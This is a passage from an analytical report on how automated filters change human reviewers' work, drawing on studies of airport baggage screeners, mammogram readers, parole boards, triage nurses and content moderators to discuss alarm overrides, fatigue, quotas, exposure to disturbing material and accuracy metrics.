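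With devices in trays, alarms helped screeners find more bombs. But the screeners dismissed 42% of the correct alarms and missed 60% of the bombs that did not set off an alarm. With devices inside bags, these figures rose to 54% and 82%. In both groups, screeners working with the machine found fewer bombs than the machine had flagged.

The first row of the table shows what the screeners did. The other rows use the same figures to estimate how other arrangements would perform. These estimates assume that the screeners would make the same decisions and that a second search always finds the bomb.

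| Arrangement | Bombs found, devices in trays | Harmless bags or trays searched | Bombs found, devices in bags | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners see every image and can dismiss alarms | 54% | 9% | 39% | 4% |
| Screeners see only alarms and can dismiss them | 44% | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| Staff search every alarmed bag, and no one views the rest | 75% | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Staff search every alarmed bag, and screeners view the rest | 85% | 18% | 80% | 13% |

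Having screeners view only the images that trigger an alarm finds the fewest bombs if they can dismiss the alarms, but does fairly well if every alarm leads to a search. With this method, letting screeners overrule correct alarms is therefore a greater danger than leaving the other images unseen. The EU addresses this danger, at least on newer machines, by requiring a second screening method after an explosives alarm.

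The estimates for bombs that triggered no alarm are weak because they depend on only four images in each condition. Huegli and colleagues attribute most of these misses to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm. The miss rates alone can't establish that, since the four bombs may have been hard to see. A fairer test would show the same images to screeners who have no detector and compare how many bombs each group finds.

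### An alarm in the wrong place

A detector can also raise an alarm on a bag that contains a weapon but mark a harmless object instead of the weapon. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, call this a *miscue*. They tested 112 professional screeners from one airport and analysed the results of 99.

Each screener judged 534 X-ray images, 64 of which contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. For every screener, the detector correctly marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 incorrect alarms. For one group, all the incorrect alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. A third group had 16 of each kind. The screeners knew that all these errors could occur.

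The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher in the two groups with miscues than among screeners whose incorrect alarms were all on harmless bags. Results for guns, which are easier to recognise, were less consistent. Even in the group with the most miscues, only half of the knives came with one, so if miscues caused the whole difference, it must have been about twice as large on those images.

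The third group saw half as many miscues as the second but found knives no more often. Huegli and colleagues suggest that people in the second group could learn that an incorrect alarm always meant a hidden weapon, and so kept looking. People in the third group had no such clue, and neither do screeners at a real checkpoint. Comparing the same screeners' performance on knives with and without a miscue would give stronger evidence that miscues do harm, because differences between the groups could also reflect who was in them.

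It isn't clear how the miscues impaired screeners' performance. Screeners may have stopped searching once they judged the marked object harmless. But all three groups spent about the same time on images with weapons, which doesn't support a large reduction in search. They may have spent that time examining the wrong object. Eye tracking could distinguish between these explanations, as it has for other searches.

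The same experiment also gives a better picture of what alarm-only viewing could miss. The bombs were not hidden inside electronic devices, and screeners found 90–93% of them, although the detector had marked only 75%. Even if screeners accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed. Nobody could have found those bombs if screeners had seen only the images with alarms. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend that staff search every alarmed bag and that screeners keep viewing all images, with or without an alarm.

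Better detectors would reduce this loss. Machines that use computed tomography, which images the bag in three dimensions, can have higher hit rates and fewer false alarms. But as long as the software misses some weapons, a miscue may be the only reason a person sees the image of a bag that contains a weapon. Staff who then swab the bag for explosives could correctly find none and return it with a knife still inside. A second search after an explosives alarm should therefore include opening the bag, or at least checking the whole image again for other weapons.

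## Fatigue and time pressure when every case is difficult

European rules require airport screeners to take a break or switch tasks after at most 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, says the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for long periods. That research began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

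Psychologists call this drop the *vigilance decrement*. One theory is that boredom causes it. If so, a filter that clears obvious negatives should help, because the remaining cases give reviewers more to think about. A rival theory, with more support, is that long periods of monitoring use up limited mental resources, in which case harder cases should make the decline worse.

People also use "fatigue" for the effects of sustained mental effort. Thinking hard for a long time is unpleasant, and people become less willing to do it. This is the kind of fatigue that a queue of hard cases is most likely to worsen, because every case demands effort.

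*Decision fatigue* is the more specific claim that after many decisions, people drift towards the easiest or safest answer, such as denying a request. Filtering out easy cases leaves reviewers with fewer but harder decisions per hour, so it should reduce decision fatigue if the cause is the number of decisions and worsen it if the cause is their difficulty.

### Does attention fade during a long session?

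Mackworth's signals were brief. Buser tested whether attention also fades when each image stays on the screen until the person decides. In the laboratory, 71 professional screeners twice searched images of cabin baggage for an hour, once with threats in half of the images and once with threats in one in eight. Some took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the others worked without breaks.

Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Breaks didn't affect detection either, though screeners who worked without them reported more distress. But after the first 20 minutes, the screeners' criterion became more liberal when threats were common and more conservative when they were rare. Tiredness should have shifted it in the same direction in both cases, so the screeners were probably adapting to the mix of images, even though they already knew how common threats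 would be.

Buser then ran a four-month field study at an international airport, in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. They stopped after about 35 minutes on average. Their hit rate for fake threats fell during a session only when they screened many images per minute. As the session went on, they also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, which suggests that they needed stronger evidence to flag a bag. Buser also reviews an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which the hit rate fell by two percentage points during sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

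Both studies suggest that pace is the problem, but neither assigned it at random, and busy periods may bring different bags as well as less time per bag. Buser's screeners could also stop when they were tired, so the data from later minutes came mostly from people who still felt able to continue.

A much larger test took place in English breast screening, where two people read every mammogram. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports CO-OPS, a randomised trial covering 1.19 million women. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, their attention should be lowest for the same women, so the researchers had them work in opposite orders for half of the batches. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women whose mammograms were read in opposite orders and 0.87% of those whose mammograms were read in the same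 order, which is not a significant difference.

CO-OPS is good evidence that reversing the order for one reader has little benefit, but it could easily have missed a substantial decline in attention. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, their errors are independent, and screening finds a cancer if either reader spots it. If both read in the same order, they both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% overall. If they read in opposite orders, they both miss 2% throughout. Even though each reader's miss rate doubles, reversing the order raises the number of cancers found by only about 0.5%, and the trial's margin of error was more than 3%.

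In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the decline directly, using the trial's time stamps to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more.

| | Start of session | 100th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women the reader would recall | 4.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Average time per case | 74 s | 61 s | 55 s |

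Recalls fell because there were fewer false alarms, and the number of cancers found didn't change significantly. The odds of finding a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 for every five cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to about 8% fewer cancers found, with a range from 21% fewer to 3% more. Over 100 cases, the English estimate is a drop of about 4%, close to the 5% drop a Norwegian study found over the first 100 cases, though only the Norwegian result was significant.

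Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women and stopped searching sooner (a lower quitting threshold). In Norway, this spared about 50 women a false alarm for every additional cancer missed. They recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. That may suit mammogram readers, who set their own pace, choose their own breaks and see mostly normal images. It's less clear that it would suit a moderator with a quota and a queue of borderline posts.

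### The parole boards

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving things as they are. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones took 5.2.

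Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation.

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the same pattern. His simulated judge decides 36% of cases in the prisoner's favour, has about an hour per session, and doesn't start a case that would run over. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Only about 13% of the cases that fit are favourable. The longer cases wait until after the break, which raises the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session.

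The simulation doesn't explain everything. Its sessions start with about 45% favourable rulings instead of the observed 65%. It also assumes the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew no details of upcoming cases. Without that foresight, the simulated drop shrinks to about 15 percentage points. Even this smaller drop appears only because Glöckner left out the last 5% of each session's data, as Danziger and colleagues did, and let consecutive rulings resemble each other slightly.

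In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker decline in new data from the same setting. They report that lawyers don't explain the decline and that session planning is unlikely to be the main reason. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The order of cases probably affects parole decisions somewhat, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size. Hunger or mood could also be responsible.

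Glöckner cites a joint replication by 23 laboratories that found little support for one proposed mechanism, *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control and decisions draw on a limited mental resource. Among 2,142 participants, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, the fall in favourable parole rulings corresponds to almost two standard deviations.

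The effect in Glöckner's simulation could also mislead researchers who study reviewers' logs. If moderators put off complicated posts when lunch is near, the last posts before lunch will be quick ones. The removal rate may then change over the morning even if nobody is tired.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) avoided many of these problems. It used data on 231,076 calls and 174 nurses from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. A journal had accepted the hypotheses and methods before the researchers saw the data, so they couldn't choose an analysis that happened to show an effect.

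The study's predictions rest on the idea that when thinking takes more effort, people gather less information about each case and rely more on what they already expect. Tired nurses would therefore be more likely to choose the rating they usually give that type of call. They would also give higher ratings, since sending a caller to a doctor is safer than leaving a doubt unresolved.

Ratings rose during the day. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m. and 19.3% around 6 p.m. But the callers may also have been different in the evening, when other clinics were closed, so Andersson and colleagues compared nurses taking calls from the same pool of patients in the same part of the afternoon. Those on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average, and those on the afternoon shift for about 40 minutes.

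The two groups made almost the same choices. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 7% higher among the nurses near the end of their shift, with an interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. A comparison of calls just before and just after a break also showed no sign of decision fatigue. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

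This study is the strongest evidence against a large, general decision-fatigue effect, but it measured which ratings nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right. The nurses also had decision-support software and a normal mix of calls, about a third of which got the lowest rating. The result might not hold for nurses who take only hard calls all day.

Other studies do find more errors late in the day. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, describes trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours in a row. The rate of major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. In a study of 2.9 million examinations, such discrepancies were more common on longer shifts, with heavier workloads and towards the end of a shift. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one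 that found financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate as they issued more in a day.

Andersson and colleagues criticise most of this literature for using existing data without deciding in advance what would count as fatigue. Differences between cases could also explain some of the results. The radiology findings are still compatible with theirs, because most of the Swedish shifts lasted only six to eight hours.

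### A quota set for the old mix of cases

Even reviewers who never tire need more time for hard cases. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and take 10 seconds each, while the other 20% are hard and take 60 seconds each. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 seconds, so a manager sets a quota of 180 cases an hour. If software then takes over all the easy cases, reviewers need 60 seconds per case, but the quota still allows only 20.

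The same mistake can lead to understaffing. Suppose 9,000 cases arrive each day and reviewing them all takes 50 hours. The filter removes 80% of the cases but only 40% of the work, because the 1,800 hard cases that remain take 30 hours. A manager who cut staff hours by 80% would leave 10 hours to do that work.

Automation can lead to higher workload limits. In *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, Trueblood gives the example of US laboratory staff who examine slides of cells. Regulators raised the daily limit from 100 slides to 200 for those who use an automated system called ThinPrep. For staff who reach the limit in an eight-hour day, that cuts the time per slide from about 4.8 minutes to 2.4.

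### Why hurrying does more harm on hard cases

*Evidence-accumulation models* also describe how people trade accuracy for speed. In these models, evidence builds up until it reaches a "target" or "no target" boundary. In a widely used version, the diffusion decision model, the evidence is noisy and moves towards the correct boundary at an average speed called the *drift rate*, which is low for hard cases. People in a hurry move both boundaries closer to the starting point, so they decide sooner, but noise is more likely to carry the evidence to the wrong boundary.

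If the evidence starts midway between the boundaries, at a distance a from each, and has drift rate v and a standard amount of noise, then

share of correct decisions = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × (1 − e^(−2av)) / (1 + e^(−2av))

Suppose the reviewer in the quota example gets 90% of hard cases right when they spend an average of 60 seconds on each. The table shows the model's predictions if they have to work three times as fast.

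| | Enough time | A third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 10 s, over 99.9% correct | 3.3 s, 99.6% correct |
| Hard cases | 60 s, 90% correct | 20 s, 76% correct |

Rushing barely affects accuracy on easy cases, because the evidence builds up so quickly that reviewers make few errors even when they require less of it before deciding. On hard cases, rushing more than doubles the error rate. A manager who tested a faster pace before automation removed the easy cases could have concluded that it did little harm, because most of the cases in the test were easy.

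The model also applies to cases that more thought cannot settle, because information is missing or the rule is unclear. These cases have a drift rate of zero. With the boundaries that give 90% accuracy on hard cases, the reviewer would spend an average of 82 seconds on each and do no better than chance. Reviewers could save the most time by learning to recognise these cases early and pass them on.

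Trueblood and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 35 students and 18 pathologists, who judged whether white blood cells were blasts, as in the feedback experiment described earlier. Three specialists had rated how difficult each image was. Participants aimed to be as accurate as possible in some blocks and had one second to answer in others. Both groups did worse under time pressure. In the fitted model, this was explained by closer decision boundaries, meaning that participants answered on less evidence. Few reviewers have to decide within a second, so the experiment is better evidence of how time pressure harms performance than of how much it does so at work.

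In other experiments, Trueblood and colleagues varied how common blasts were. Students mainly shifted their starting point towards the more common answer, while laboratory professionals mainly changed how they evaluated the cells, which alters the drift rate. Signal detection theory can't separate these two biases, because both appear as a change in criterion.

This difference matters when time is short. Suppose the reviewer in the example expects few targets and so starts 18% of the way from the midpoint to the "no target" boundary. With enough time, they miss 16% of the hard targets, compared with 10% if they had no bias. When they hurry, the boundaries move closer but the starting point doesn't change, so it is now 35% of the way to "no target". They then miss 42%, compared with 24% without the bias. A tight quota can therefore magnify the low-prevalence effect. More time would help a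 reviewer with this kind of bias, but it would do less for one who has come to interpret the cases themselves differently.

There is little evidence on how people perform when they do only difficult work for months. The screeners, mammogram readers, judges and nurses in these studies all worked on ordinary mixes of cases, and none of the studies compared the same staff before and after software took over the easy ones. An organisation could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to a mixed queue or an all-hard one, both without quotas, and measuring their accuracy on the same hard cases early and late in the day. A third group with the all-hard queue and the old quota would show how much of any loss in accuracy came from lack of time.

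## Concentrated exposure to disturbing material in moderation queues

The posts that software leaves for content moderators can be distressing as well as hard to judge. Automation concentrates the disturbing posts when it clears harmless ones, but it spares moderators some of the worst material when it removes obvious abuse. Many platforms remove such abuse by matching uploads against a database of known images. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, places this step before publication in its outline of a typical moderation system. Classifiers and user reports then send posts to human moderators.

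### Share, total and exposure per person

Suppose 100 moderators each read 1,000 posts a day, and 2% of those 100,000 posts are disturbing. One filter clears 80% of the posts that aren't disturbing, and another removes 75% of those that are. In the last column of the table, the company cuts its staff so that each remaining moderator still reads 1,000 posts a day.

| Filter | Disturbing posts left | Posts in queue | Share disturbing | Seen per moderator, all 100 stay | Seen per moderator, staff cut |
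|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2.0% | 20 | – |
| Clears harmless posts | 2,000 | 21,600 | 9.3% | 20 | 93 |
| Removes known abuse | 500 | 98,500 | 0.5% | 5 | 5 |
| Does both | 500 | 20,100 | 2.5% | 5 | 25 |

With both filters and a smaller staff, the team sees 75% fewer disturbing posts, but each of the 20 or so remaining moderators sees 25 a day, up from 20. The company could truthfully announce a large fall in total exposure even though exposure has risen for every moderator it still employs.

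If moderators read the whole queue, each person's exposure is multiplied by the share of disturbing posts that remain divided by the share of staff who remain. Here that is 0.25/0.20, or about 1.25. A company that halves a team therefore has to automate at least half of the disturbing posts to keep each person's exposure from rising.

Keeping all the moderators employed doesn't prevent disturbing posts from becoming more concentrated. With a filter clearing harmless posts, each of the 100 moderators would still see 20 disturbing posts a day. But at their old speed they would review their 216 posts in less than two hours, with fewer harmless ones between the disturbing ones. If they slow down because the posts are harder, they will spend longer looking at each disturbing one. When all posts take equally long, the time a moderator spends on disturbing material is the disturbing share of the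 queue times the length of the shift. In an eight-hour shift, that is about 10 minutes if 2% of the queue is disturbing and 44 minutes if 9.3% is.

### What companies say about exposure, and what still reaches people

TikTok and Meta both present automation as a relief for moderators. TikTok says improving its software reduces the number of potentially distressing videos moderators view and lets them focus on context and nuance. Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content". The decisions it reserves for people include appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Those reports are likely to involve some of the most disturbing material on the platform, so Meta's plan could reduce the number of graphic posts moderators see more than the severity of those posts.

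Meta says AI already does half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes a goal of more than 90% for certain formats by the end of the year. If AI's share of review for a format rose from 50% to 90%, people would have 80% less of it to review. If Meta also cut its reviewers by 80%, each remaining reviewer would see fewer disturbing posts only if AI took over more than 80% of the disturbing posts that people review now.

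TikTok removed 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, more than 97% of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). People therefore removed fewer than 6 million, compared with about 22 million in the last quarter of 2025, based on the figures given earlier. If the percentages for both quarters measure the same thing, human removals fell by about three-quarters in six months. Without staff numbers, outsiders can't calculate how much exposure per moderator changed. Removal figures also exclude the disturbing videos that moderators watch and decide to leave up.

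Some other percentages that platforms publish are even less useful for measuring exposure. In November 2025, a TikTok spokesperson said that more than 99% of the company's removals of violating content were proactive, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), an earlier letter to British MPs, explains that proactive removal means the company's own teams detected the content before a user reported it. Moderators may therefore have watched all of the content that TikTok counts as proactively removed.

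Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people remove what the algorithms miss, including "pornography, and lots of it", terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. Her account suggests that the cases reaching people are not all subtle and mild. But it is one person's recollection, and it doesn't establish whether moderators see more or less of such material than they used to.

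Most of the unions' published objections concern users and jobs. In Quinn's *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts*, the Trades Union Congress warns that TikTok's plan to cut hundreds of London jobs endangers users and amounts to union-busting. An official of another union, quoted by SpaceDaily, called the AI "hastily developed" and "immature". These criticisms could be right even if moderators benefit, because software can judge posts badly and still spare people from watching them. According to Nation.Cymru, the parliamentary committee that questioned TikTok complained that the company had not shared the data or risk assessment behind its plans.

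The staffing cuts bear more directly on exposure. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta employees describe "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. Meta disputes that its system is failing and says its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people and finds 10% more violations. Those figures cover accuracy, but not how much disturbing material each remaining reviewer sees.

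Some cuts also move the work to other people. SpaceDaily reports that TikTok planned to transfer the London work to other European offices and outside contractors. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes similar transfers alongside layoffs in Ireland and Spain. Exposure measured only in London would fall to zero even if people elsewhere were watching the same videos.

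### Studies of moderators' mental health

*The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the harms of the work and possible remedies. It is a useful guide to earlier research, but it has no sample of its own, so it can't provide a rate of illness. Later surveys have supplied some figures.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that 34.6% of respondents to an earlier anonymous online survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues had moderate to severe psychological distress on the CORE-10, a ten-question scale. The researchers couldn't establish who had seen the survey invitation, and people harmed by the job may have been more willing to answer.

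The 2025 study avoided much of that problem by surveying 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress. The figure may be lower because distressed people were overrepresented in the earlier survey, but the 2025 respondents were also younger, mostly in Asia instead of Europe, and had done the job for an average of 21 months, compared with 52. Neither survey had a comparison group.

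*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and separately studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area alongside 26 data labellers and technical-support workers. The Seattle participants also had clinical interviews for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories and constant alertness. Such interviews are a better basis for a diagnosis than a questionnaire. The American diagnostic manual counts exposure through pictures and videos as trauma only when it is part of someone's job, so moderators can qualify for the diagnosis.

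| Result | International moderators | Seattle moderators | Comparison workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD by interview | – | 1 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Above the depression cut-off on a questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder by interview | – | 3 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Past major depression by interview | – | 11 of 19 | 7 of 26 |

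Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the questionnaire's PTSD cut-off, but interviewers diagnosed only one with current PTSD, so the 25.9% among international moderators cannot be read as a rate of diagnosed illness. The international figures also warrant caution because *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025), which examined 143 studies that validate psychological measures, found serious gaps in the regions where much moderation work takes place.

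The interviews provide the best evidence that moderators fare worse than similar workers, but that evidence is weak. Gauthier and colleagues report a significant difference in current mood disorders (p = 0.04). An exact test is more appropriate for counts as small as 3 and 0, and it gives a p-value of about 0.07. The difference in mood disorders had disappeared three months later. Interviewers also gave moderators PTSD symptom scores that were 1.5 standard deviations higher, but they rated these symptoms only in people with a qualifying traumatic exposure. All 19 moderators had one, but only one comparison worker did, so the method produced part of the difference in PTSD scores.

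Not all the results point to harm. The comparison workers were more likely than moderators to drink at hazardous levels (38.5% versus 10.5%). In Spence and DeMarco's company, about half of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support said the move had improved their well-being. However, answering angry customers may itself be stressful, a limitation Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparison group.

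### Does more exposure do more harm?

A filter that doubles the number of disturbing posts moderators see would matter most if harm rises with exposure. Spence and DeMarco report that it does, but their results look more like a step between daily and less frequent exposure than a steady increase. On a distress scale from 0 to 40, moderators who encountered distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher than those who encountered it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who encountered it less often. The weekly or monthly group therefore scored only about 0.2 points above the group with the rarest exposure. Secondary trauma (symptoms that come from other people's suffering) followed the same pattern.

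The direction of causation is also uncertain. The survey asked how often people saw content *they found distressing*. Someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of the same queue distressing and so report more frequent exposure.

Gauthier and colleagues asked a more neutral question, about hours per day spent on potentially distressing content, and found no reliable link with PTSD or depression. This is weak evidence that longer exposure is harmless. Most participants spent around four hours a day or less on such content, possibly because employers limit it. In the international sample, each extra hour was associated with 0.64 more points on a PTSD questionnaire, on which a score of 27.5 suggests the disorder, but the interval ran from −0.64 to 1.91. For a moderator who went from two hours to seven, that interval is compatible with anything from a 3-point fall to a 10-point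 rise.

The analysis may also have hidden part of any effect, because it adjusted for how many intrusive memories of work people had and how much these upset them. If disturbing posts cause PTSD symptoms through such memories, comparing people with equally upsetting memories removes much of that effect.

Hours and days are crude measures of exposure. None of these surveys counted the disturbing items each person saw or graded their severity. Spence and DeMarco recorded types of content (77% of moderators saw hate speech and 34% saw child sexual abuse material) but compared symptoms only with how often moderators were exposed. Gonzalez and Matias cite daily quotas from 100 to 1,000 items, so two moderators who report three hours of exposure could have seen very different amounts.

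None of these studies compares moderators before and after automation. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, from December 2025, follows moderators for 18 months, but they were using a resilience programme at the time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the work from those of the programme. A platform could get better evidence by introducing a new filter in randomly chosen teams first. It could use its logs to measure the number, type and severity of items each person reviews, and independent clinicians could interview both groups before the change and some months later. The study should also track people who leave, because those most harmed by the work may quit before the second interview.

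### What court cases establish

Litigation shows that some moderators have become seriously ill. Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with PTSD diagnoses, according to Gonzalez and Matias. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that a moderator's mental illness was work-related. Doctors in Barcelona have described a patient who developed PTSD after working as a content moderator (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, 2024).

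These lawsuits can't be used to estimate how common the illness is among moderators. People join a lawsuit because they believe the job harmed them, so a count of diagnoses among plaintiffs leaves out moderators who stayed well and those who became ill but never sued. A settlement also doesn't establish that the work caused the illness, since a company may pay to avoid a trial.

### Greyscale, blurring and softened text

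Platforms can also change how disturbing material looks. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurred images with reviewers doing live work, and measured their mood, speed and accuracy. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises the result as more positive emotions without worse performance. But *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) notes that reviewers couldn't always make out the content of the blurred images. Greyscale removes the red from blood and leaves the shapes intact, so it is probably the safer default.

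In 2020, Das and colleagues tried to fix the problem with blurring by letting people reveal parts of an image when they needed to. They compared six designs with online crowdworkers and found that interactive blurring could reduce the emotional impact without a loss of accuracy or speed. *HateBuffer* also describes tests with video, in which blurring and greyscale left accuracy about the same. Turning the video into a cartoon seemed to ease negative emotions.

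Blurring may protect moderators less on a filtered queue, because software could often have judged the same images that a moderator can judge through a blur. Suppose a moderator gets 25 disturbing images a day. If they can decide 70% of them without removing the blur, they see seven or eight clearly. If software has already removed most of the recognisable images, and the moderator can decide only 20% of the 25 through the blur, they see 20 clearly. A test on an unfiltered mix of images would therefore overestimate how much blurring helps on a filtered queue.

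*HateBuffer* tested a similar idea for text with 80 people who moderated comments on a fictional news site. The tool hid which group a comment attacked and paraphrased the offensive words, but moderators could ask for the original. Those using the tool rated the comments as less hateful, but their mood and fatigue were no better than those of people who read the originals. They were no less accurate and caught a slightly larger share of the hateful comments.

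Changing how a post is presented, such as by showing it in greyscale, can alter how severe it seems without making moderators miss more violations. This might not hold when rules depend on degree, such as a rule that allows injuries but bans gore. A platform that tests greyscale should report hit and false-alarm rates separately for borderline posts, because overall accuracy can hide a shift in moderators' thresholds.

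### Rotation, limits and breaks

Rotation spreads disturbing posts among moderators without reducing the number they must review. In the example with both filters, 20 moderators have 500 disturbing posts to review each day. The company could give everyone 25 a day, or send all 500 to four people, who would see 125 each. If a different four took them each day, every moderator would review disturbing posts on only one day of a five-day week. Each moderator would still see 125 a week, the same as with an even split.

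Spence and DeMarco's results give some reason to prefer the rotation, because only daily exposure was associated with clearly higher distress. But the study measured how often people saw distressing content, not how much they saw at once, and seeing 125 such posts in a day may cause harm that seeing 25 would not. Rotation could also affect accuracy, because moderators who change queues may keep applying the threshold from their old queue, and people who see severe abuse only one day a week have less practice at judging it.

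Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily limits on exposure and suggest studying how platforms time and group disturbing content, but they didn't test any of these measures. Among the studies described so far, the best controlled evidence on breaks comes from Buser's baggage screeners, who reported less distress when they took breaks and detected threats equally well with or without them. X-rays of luggage aren't upsetting, though, so that result concerns the strain of long sessions more than the effects of disturbing content.

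A limit also requires enough staff. If each moderator may see at most 15 disturbing posts a day, the company needs at least 34 people to review all 500, not the 20 it would need based on the size of the queue alone. If it sets the limit but keeps 20 people, 200 disturbing posts will go unreviewed every day.

### Does habituation change judgements of severity?

People often react less strongly to something after seeing it many times, which psychologists call *habituation*. Moderators report desensitisation and detachment, according to Spence and DeMarco. This might protect them, but it could also affect their decisions. A moderator who judges a post partly by how shocking it feels will need a more extreme post to feel the same shock, so their threshold for removal will rise.

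Other reactions could instead lead reviewers to remove too much. Gonzalez and Matias describe reviewers who became hypervigilant around children and more distrustful of other people after working with abuse material. A reviewer in that state might see signs of abuse in an innocent family photograph and remove it.

Neither possibility has much direct evidence, because the mental-health surveys don't measure accuracy and the drift experiments described earlier had people judge dots, faces and research proposals. Even a clear change in moderators' severity ratings would be hard to attribute to habituation, since a borderline post can look mild next to worse ones, as range-frequency theory predicts, even if the moderator hasn't become numb.

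A platform could separate the effect of context from habituation by having new moderators and moderators with a year's experience rate the same borderline posts in two settings, once among severe posts and once among mild ones. It would record both their emotional reactions and their severity ratings. If context is responsible, both groups should rate the posts as milder when they appear among severe ones. If habituation is responsible, the experienced group should react less than the new moderators in both settings, and if it also distorts judgement, their severity ratings should be lower too. If only their emotional reaction is weaker, they have become used to the material without losing their sense of how serious it is.

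## Measuring reviewer accuracy when easy cases are gone

A reviewer who correctly judges 98% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones will score 93.4% on a queue where 80% of cases are easy. If software takes over the easy cases, the same reviewer will score 75%. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would see a drop of about 18 points, though the reviewer's accuracy on hard cases has not changed.

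Comparing reviewers by overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. A colleague who gets 97% of easy cases and 65% of hard cases right is less accurate on both types. But if that colleague still reviews the old mix of cases, their overall accuracy is 90.6%, more than 15 points above the better reviewer's.

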